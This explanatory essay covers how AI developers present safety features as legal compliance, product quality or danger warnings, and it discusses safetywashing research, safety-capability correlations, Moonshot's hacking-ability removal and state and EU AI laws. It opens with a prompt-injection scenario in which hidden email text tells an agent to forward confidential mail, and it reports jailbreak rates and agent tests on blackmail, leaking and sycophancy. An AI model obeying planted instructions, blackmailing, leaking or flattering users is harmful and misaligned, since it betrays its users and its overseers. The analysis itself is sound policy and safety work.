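# How AI developers present safety features: as legal compliance, as product quality, or as a warning

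## One safety feature, several audiences

Companies that develop large language models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build in features that make harm less likely, and they have to describe those features to regulators, customers, investors and competitors. A developer can present the same feature as compliance with a legal duty, as a reason to buy the product, or as a response to a danger that its own model creates. All of these descriptions may be accurate, but a reader who takes the feature for a legal minimum will act differently from one who takes it for a selling point or a warning.

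A safety property is a measurable feature of a model, or of how its developer deploys it, that makes harm less likely or less severe. One example is refusing to help with weapons. Capability is how well a model performs the tasks users want done, such as fixing a bug or summarising a contract.

### A model that resists hidden instructions

Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a model that can act as well as talk, to go through recent email and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message looks like an ordinary vendor inquiry but contains instructions, in white text the user can't see, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The agent reads these instructions too and may follow them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this scenario in November 2025 to explain prompt injection, the security term for instructions that an attacker plants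 in material a model will process. Browsing makes the problem worse because anyone can publish a web page, and an agent with a browser can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

Anthropic defends Claude at several points against instructions planted in the content it reads. It trains the model on simulated web pages containing such instructions and rewards it for ignoring them. Separate programs called classifiers scan incoming content for these instructions, and in some products another classifier blocks dangerous actions that Claude attempts.

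A developer can measure how well these protections work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, gives results for 129 simulated browsing environments, with ten attempts by the attacker in each. With the outer safeguards off and extended reasoning on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With the strongest safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5. Claude Mythos 5 was better than Opus 5 at biology research and hacking, yet 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it without safeguards, which is why safety and capability need separate names.

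### Three ways to describe it

In the compliance frame, a developer presents a safety feature as a way to comply with a law, a standard or an official commitment. For the running example, it might write, "Testing our model against instructions hidden in web pages is part of how we meet our legal duty to assess and reduce risk."

In the capability frame, the developer presents the safety feature as a benefit to the buyer: "You can trust our model with your inbox and your browser, because instructions hidden in web pages almost never mislead it."

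A danger warning is a developer's public statement that its model has a dangerous ability, often given as the reason for restricting access. For example, a developer might say, "Our model operates a browser so well that an attacker who hijacked it with a hidden instruction could empty your bank account. We are therefore limiting access to a thousand people for now."

The sentences are invented, but developers have published similar ones for each. The Opus 5 system card refers readers to a Frontier Compliance Framework, in which Anthropic sets out how it meets its obligations under California and EU rules. In a November 2025 post, Anthropic used the capability frame, announcing that Claude Opus 4.5 "sets a new standard in robustness to prompt injections", though it conceded in the same paragraph that the problem is far from solved. OpenAI went further a month later. It wrote in a post reported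 by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent mode of its own browser "expands the security threat surface". It also reported early promise in its methods for finding new attacks before outsiders use them. Both posts describe progress and a remaining danger, so a journalist could draw a reassuring or an alarming headline from either.

A developer can also combine these presentations. In its launch post *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic called Fable 5 state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested, then warned in the next paragraph that without safeguards people could misuse the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage. This emphasis on safety dates back to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that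 some observers saw that emphasis as an effort to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology.

### Framing, lying and washing

The word "frame" comes from the study of political communication. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and giving them prominence in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. In the running example, the problem in the compliance frame is unmanaged risk and the remedy is a documented process. In the capability frame, the problem is an assistant that nobody dares to connect to their email, and the remedy is to buy a better one. In the danger warning, the problem is the attacker and the remedy is restricted access.

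Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Among people told that one programme would save 200 for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Among those told that 400 would die under that programme, 22% preferred it.

Nobody in the experiment was told anything false. Framing differs from lying in that a frame can consist entirely of true statements, because it works through emphasis and, as Entman stressed, omission. The results of the browsing test for Opus 5 can be framed in several ways using only true statements. No attack got past the strongest safeguards. Without safeguards, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments, and another Claude model, Sonnet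 5, did better. A salesperson would lead with the unbroken safeguards and a critic with the 11 environments. Anthropic did not include the product's ordinary protections in the test, so customers who use those instead of the strongest ones get no figure.

A document written for one audience can also omit a whole topic that another document covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the launch post for the model, opens with performance and price. Its short passage on safety calls the model the least susceptible to being tricked into misuse. The post's text never uses the term "prompt injection", although the system card counts resistance to it among the model's largest gains in safety tests on agents.

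The words "washing" and "pretext" often come up in these disputes, and both are harsher than "framing". *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes washing as promoting a positive value as the defining quality of a practice even when the practice has negative effects. AI researchers use "safetywashing" more narrowly, to mean presenting an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. A pretext is a justification that hides the real motive, so a critic needs evidence about intentions to prove one. Framing is subtler than either. Yew and Judge allow that a company's frame can divert attention from a regulatory question while the technology still gives people significant protection.

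The running example may include a case of this kind. In a reply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that works on AI testing, Anthropic (2026) explained prompt injection at length, set out its defences, and argued that overly prescriptive policy would lock in designs too early. Yew and Judge point to a similar argument from 2024, when the company said California should not legislate too prescriptively too soon because AI testing was immature. A reader may find the argument convenient for the company and still accept from test results that the defences stop attacks, though those results are very little evidence of the company's motive.

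### Who reads the description, and where

| Audience | What it decides | Documents most likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether to permit a release, open an inquiry or impose a penalty | Safety framework, system card, consultation response |
| Business buyers | Whether to sign a contract, and which data and systems to connect | Launch post, system card |
| Consumers | Whether to use the product, and what access to give it | Launch post, help pages |
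| Investors | What price to pay for a share of the company | Share prospectus, launch post |
| Rivals | How fast to release, and whether to match a safeguard | System card, launch post |
| Governments as customers | Whether to buy, and with which restrictions in place | System card, contract papers |

Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. System cards can include unfavorable results. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

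A safety framework is a published policy that covers a developer's models in general and sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and California law now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

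Buyers and journalists first read the launch post, the announcement on the company's website. Help pages tend to be blunter. On the help page for its browser extension, Anthropic tells consumers that prompt injection is the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser.

Government bodies often ask for comments before they write guidance, and a developer's answer is called a consultation response. The January 2026 notice that Anthropic answered (Federal Register, 2026) said only that responses "may inform" CAISI's evaluations, technical guidelines and other work on agent security. Many others besides developers tried to influence that work. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts over 80 substantive comments.

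A company that offers shares to the public gives investors a document called a prospectus. Securities law can make the company liable for misleading statements or important omissions in it, so a selection of facts that draws no objection in a launch post may be a legal problem in a prospectus.

Anthropic told CAISI that large enterprises and regulated industries need security guarantees before they will let agents into sensitive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that a more intelligent model is no longer enough for a release and that developers also need tools and updates that address customers' concerns. Anthropic's account deserves some caution because the company used it to argue that market incentives already push towards better security, and a government that believes this has less reason to regulate.

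Rival developers read the comparisons. On a shared test of hidden instructions, or prompt injection, the Opus 5 system card reports that an attacker's chance of success within fifteen attempts is 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison and its own model won, but it tested its models without extra safeguards and the others as their makers offer them to the public. Anthropic argues in its reply to CAISI that shared measurements encourage a "race to the top". A week later, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, reproduced the figures with a qualification that a sales page would be unlikely to lead with: preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, even as defenders get much better at blocking it in specific ones.

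Most of these documents are public. A developer therefore cannot count on each audience reading only the text meant for it.

### What safety costs, and when it costs less than nothing

The capability cost of safety is the performance, speed or usefulness that a model loses when its developer adds a safety property. Researchers usually call it the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

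$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. A positive result means a loss. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), an adjustment towards human values raised a small Qwen model's score on a truthfulness test from 56.37 to 61.05 but lowered its score on grade-school mathematics from 82.22 to 65.50. A Llama model of similar size lost only about two points in mathematics from the same treatment. The result can also be negative, which means a gain. The safety training in *QA-LIGN* (2025) raised accuracy on the same mathematics test by 4.09% over the baseline. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general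 performance, which looks too strong. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts a tax only where performance falls, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

Benchmark scores don't measure everything users notice. A classifier that blocks harmless requests makes the product worse, even though the model is just as good at mathematics. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe would pass. According to the launch post, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Refusals by the model itself raise the same issue. In a test of cybersecurity requests to coding agents, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%, but Sonnet 5 helped with 91.55% of the permitted ones and Opus 5 with 99.82%. A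 buyer who saw only the refusal rates would pick Sonnet 5, even though Opus 5 might suit them better.

Benchmarks also miss gains from safety features. Careful customers can give an agent more kinds of work if it resists hidden instructions, and Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that better resistance had informed its decision to open its browser extension to every Max plan subscriber. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) similarly says that the company can offer Fable to all users because of its misuse safeguards. In cases like these, the safety feature makes the model more useful, even if its test scores don't change.

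Developers can easily present a safety feature as product quality when it makes the product more capable. If it makes the product worse for the buyer, at least partly to protect other people, the developer needs to point to a law or a danger to justify it. These drawbacks also affect whether developers add the feature at all. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that sacrifice little capability and take little work to add.

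### The order of the decisions

A developer with a new safety feature first has to establish whether the feature itself reduces harm or merely reflects a more capable model. It can then compare what it would gain and risk by presenting the feature as legal compliance, as product quality, or as a warning to the public about the model. Next, it chooses which results to publish and which to show only to a regulator or a customer. It has to keep the resulting statements to buyers, investors and governments consistent. Finally, it decides how much access to give outsiders who want to check its claims.

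## Sorting safety properties from capability gains

If a more capable model would have shown the same improvement anyway, a developer can truthfully advertise a better product, but crediting the improvement to safety work would be safetywashing.

Argument alone rarely settles whether a safety property improves simply because models become more capable. For example, it seems plausible that resistance to inputs designed to confuse a model comes with intelligence, since both depend on good generalisation, but just as plausible that it doesn't, since intelligent people still fall for optical illusions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected opposing arguments like these for several areas of safety research and found that the arguments predicted the measurements badly. They proposed a calculation instead, which anyone with enough test scores can repeat.

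### The correlation method

Ren and colleagues studied 26 chat models, which developers tuned for conversation, and separately analysed 27 base models, which only learned to continue text. They collected each model's scores on twelve capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They standardised the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.

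The next step turns twelve scores into one. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. The capability score of model $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its standardised score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models, so a model that does well on one of the tests usually does well on the others.

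Finally, they ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, with every test arranged so that a higher score means safer. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings. If no models tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

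The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission exams, correlate at 0.815. A safety test whose correlation with capability tests falls in that range is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

### An example with five invented models

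Suppose there are five models, two capability tests and three safety tests. All the test scores are percentages.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Avoiding false beliefs | Resisting jailbreaks | Lacking weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | −1.75 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 65 | −0.75 | 45 | 90 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 60 | −0.50 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 0.75 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
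| E | 80 | 95 | 2.25 | 70 | 80 | 40 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its refusals. The average score is 60 in maths and 70 in reading, with a standard deviation of 14.14 on both tests. Model A is 20 points below average in maths and 15 below in reading, so its standardised scores are −1.41 and −1.06. With only two tests whose scores rise together, principal component analysis always gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so A's capability score is (−1.41 − 1.06)/√2 = −1.75.

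The ranking for avoiding false beliefs matches the capability ranking except that B and C swap places. Each of their ranks differs by 1, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks the squared differences add up to 20, which gives a correlation of 0, and for weapons knowledge they add up to 38, which gives −0.9.

If the developer of model E advertised its 70% on false beliefs as a safety achievement, a sceptic could reply that E is just the most capable model. The developer would have a stronger case with E's 80% on jailbreaks, because D is nearly as capable and scores 50%. Five models are too few for a real study, however. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high about 4% of the time.

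### Which tests rose with capability

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked general capability. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long documents (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
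| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| ANLI | Handles sentences chosen to trip up older models | 0.82 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Keeps refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
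| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but worse on tests of conduct. As capability increased, resistance to confusing inputs rose on the older ANLI test but fell slightly on jailbreaks.

The choice of formula can also decide the result. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

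$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p(c)-c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p(c)(1-p(c))\right]$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p(c)$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, where lower is better. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is equally well calibrated but scores 0.24 because it is less accurate. Across chat models, calibration as measured by the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. When Ren and colleagues used the square root of the first part alone, the correlation fell to 0.201. A developer could therefore report a large gain in "calibration" after training a model that is more accurate but no better calibrated.

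*Safetywashing* also reports that Google DeepMind used part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety metric even though scores on that part have a 0.77 correlation with capability. BBQ has one set of ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a second set with enough information to answer. Google DeepMind used the second set, which is meant for comparison. The paper recommends that developers of new safety tests report each test's correlation with capability, and that researchers recheck old tests as training methods change.

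### Agents and newer models

Most of those tests only ask a model to produce text, so they don't cover what agents do. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two exams, one on general academic knowledge and one on graduate-level science. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at multi-step customer-service tasks, at only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and at −0.44 with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

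With more models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16 (40 models) and the jailbreak correlation rose to 0.34 (41 models), though neither change is statistically reliable. In the same project, two safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A launch-post chart that compares a handful of models is therefore very weak evidence about whether a safety property is separate from capability.

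A low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety either. On R-Judge, where models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can appear safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on the science exam, had the safest score among 18 models, 0.89.

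*PropensityBench* (2025) also found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety as an agent. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agents and concluded that improvements in capability and safety appear "only partially correlated". They argue that this is because an agent's safety depends less on how well it reasons than on how it handles ambiguous requests and untrusted text by default. The review's safety evidence comes from two studies, published in 2023 and 2024, so it adds an interpretation but no new data. In one of those studies, hidden instructions succeeded about 24% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, then a leading model, and about 47% of the time with a stronger attack prompt.

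### Human feedback as safety and as usefulness

Developers have presented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training technique, as both a safety measure and a capability gain. In this technique, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the chat model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Supporters describe the goal as a model that is "helpful, harmless, and honest", which combines a safety claim ("harmless") with a claim about product quality ("helpful"). A rater who picks the answer with working code, for example, is rewarding competence.

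Scores on the usual tests of this kind of alignment tend to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations by standards meant to match human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers. Some of the best base models even beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Researchers also disagree about what the Arena measures. Ren and colleagues examined it as an alignment test, while *PropensityBench* uses the same leaderboard, now called LMArena, as its measure of general capability.

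Tuning a model for conversation may also worsen some safety properties. Chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models. Training on human approval can't fully explain sycophancy, because base models also became more sycophantic as they became more capable, with a correlation of −0.66.

Training a model on human ratings can help with safety, since a developer can ask raters to reward refusals of dangerous requests. But a high score on a preference test only supports a claim about usefulness. To support a claim about safety, the developer needs to test for the particular harm before and after the training.

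### Three groups of safety properties

Accuracy is one of the safety properties that rise with capability. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its model Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the share of false claims on the company's own stress test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, and reports gains in every domain. One would expect fewer false claims from such a general improvement, but comparing two models can't show how much of the drop came from work aimed specifically at accuracy. A developer would naturally present such a gain as product quality.

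How reliably a model refuses harmful requests depends little on its capability. In the July 2026 version of *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which tests such refusals, scores ran from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Extra reasoning didn't obviously help. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.48, and DeepSeek V3.2, run without reasoning, scored 0.52, though this is only one pair.

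Resistance to hidden instructions, the example from the first section, also belongs in this group. In the data from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.3-70B both score about 50% on the science exam, but they score 0.94 and 0.31, respectively, on resisting planted instructions. The developer seems to matter more than capability. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking and more than half of the variation in jailbreak safety. A developer with a good result in this group can fairly claim credit for it to a regulator or a customer, because a more capable model wouldn't automatically have produced it.

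The boundary between these groups can shift with the definition of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers used to count refusals and now increasingly ask whether a safe answer is also helpful, for example by explaining why the model can't comply. This change is sensible, but writing a good explanation takes skill, so scores on the newer tests will probably rise more with capability than refusal counts do.

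The remaining group consists of safety properties that reduce capability. A developer can detect this reduction by comparing one model with and without the safety feature, and Moonshot has published such a comparison. A negative correlation between safety and capability isn't enough to put a property in this group, because it shows only that more capable models tend to be less safe in some respect.

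### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make it work, then run or modify it. Safeguards that depend on refusal are weak protection for such a model because users can train them away and the developer can't recall the file. K3's refusals were already weak, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) in British and American government tests described by NIST, the US standards institute.

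While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

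A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin, and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%. Without the removal, the share of hacking tasks solved would have risen by 57.2 percentage points over K3, so Moonshot's removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. Maier calls the result more modest than its presentation suggests, which seems right, but he points out that developers rarely publish a comparison like this.

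Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It did not promise a model that can't hack. In December 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found the released model about as good as Anthropic's June 2026 model on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The result fits Moonshot's aim but also shows how little that aim guarantees. The institute concluded that open models still trail closed ones by about as much as before, while the hacking ability available to everyone has grown.

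Moonshot explained the removal by citing the danger, in a launch post that opens with coding, 3D design and financial research. Presenting it as a product improvement would have been hard to justify, since customers who test their own software for flaws get a weaker tool, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their systems. Moonshot could not easily have cited a legal duty either, because China had proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws only a week earlier, and they were still open for comment. The 9.5 points measure only lost hacking ability, not whether ordinary coding suffered, although the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a general coding test.

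### Can a capability gain count as safety?

One objection to the correlation method is that people harmed by a wrong answer don't care where the error came from. If a larger training run makes a model give fewer wrong drug doses, fewer patients get hurt, and it seems perverse to say this isn't safety just because the model's mathematics score also rose. Ren and colleagues accept part of this objection, agreeing that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents.

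They reply that the same training also makes a model more useful to people who want to cause harm, as suggested by the correlation of −0.88 for biological weapons knowledge. Gains in accuracy therefore don't show that total risk has fallen. They add that properties that improve with scale will improve without help, so safety researchers should work on the remaining problems.

The reply works well against broad claims and as advice on research priorities, but less well against narrow claims. A hospital choosing between two models today has good reason to prefer the one that makes fewer errors, even if every model will make fewer next year. A developer can truthfully tell that hospital that its new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but can't infer from this that the model is safer overall. For example, K3.1 Pro makes about a third as many false claims as K3 on Moonshot's stress test, but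 solves more than twice as many of its hacking tasks, even after the removal.

A high correlation across models also doesn't rule out that a particular technique helps. Researchers can test this by holding the model fixed and changing only the technique. Albayaydh and colleagues note that agents with safety training were substantially harder to hijack with hidden instructions than agents of comparable capability that had only been prompted. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such controlled comparisons, because early work on how well image models handle corrupted pictures adjusted for general capability, but later work dropped the adjustment. They prefer tests with the control built in, like the calibration measure that leaves out accuracy. For a developer that wants credit for a specific safety technique, comparing the model with and without it is still the most direct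 evidence, but outsiders can repeat the comparison only if the developer gives them both versions.

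## Presenting safety as compliance

A developer can present a safety feature as compliance only if a rule covers it, and many safety features have no such rule. California's main AI safety law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm from a browser agent that obeys hidden instructions and forwards someone's confidential email is far below that threshold. A developer would therefore be overstating the law if it told customers that California requires its everyday defences against prompt injection.

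Safety rules often require developers to write something down. The California law sets no minimum score on any test. If a developer complies with it, a buyer learns that the developer has published a policy and followed it, but not how well the model resists attacks.

### California's SB 53

The law is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

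A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. This summary can appear in a system card. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. It also sends summaries of the risks from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these stay confidential.

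The rule most relevant to framing bans materially false or misleading statements. It covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk, and a large developer's statements about following its own framework. The ban also applies outside formal reports, so a launch post or an interview could violate it, either by exaggerating a danger or by playing one down. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

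Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and more on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

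Developers that sign this chapter must write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must justify the developer's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, which SB 53 doesn't require. The public may see less than under SB 53, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

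The Code contains no general ban on misleading the public. But from August 2, 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that answers the Commission's requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### New York's law and federal preemption

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53. It has the same computing power and revenue thresholds and also requires published frameworks and model reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must also register with the state, which opened a portal for this on November 10, 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates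 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. The New York penalties in the table come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force; fines possible since August | Starts January 1, 2027 |
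| Safety framework | Public | To the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public |
| Report on each model | Public | To the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

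Federal law could still override the state laws, which is known as preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told advisers to draft a national framework to override those laws. Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it alone. In November 2026 New York was still preparing to enforce its law.

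SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own. A developer that tells customers "we do this because California requires it" should therefore expect to rewrite that sentence one day. It can also mention any better reasons it has for the safety feature.

### How a voluntary policy became a legal duty

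Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, and then asked a group of experts for recommendations.

In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently. It therefore made frameworks compulsory, using the companies' voluntary policies as the model.

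Lawmakers weakened the bill through amendments. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, made risk assessments of internal models confidential, and required actual harm for some kinds of incident to be reportable.

Developers' remaining duty is mostly to keep their own promises. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Since January 2026, a developer that breaks its framework has risked a lawsuit as well as the bad press it already risked in 2024.

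### What a developer gains

One benefit of presenting safety as compliance is legal certainty. Under SB 53, a developer can meet its reporting duty by putting the required information in its system card, without writing a separate document. In the EU, a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while Meta, which did not sign, has to show this in its own way. A company that expects questions from regulators in several places can refer them all to one well-organised set of documents.

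Presenting safety as compliance may also help a developer sell to banks, hospitals and government agencies, whose lawyers have to approve what they buy. It helps only modestly, because neither California nor the Commission certifies that a model is safe. A bank that worries about hidden instructions will still want the test results.

The benefit developers themselves stress is that the law holds their rivals to a minimum standard. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models would be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is plausible, because a company that already publishes its tests spends little more when the law requires it to, and a competitor can no longer save money by staying silent. But SB 53 leaves the content of safety frameworks largely to developers, so the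 standard is only as strict as each competitor's own framework.

### A promise becomes enforceable

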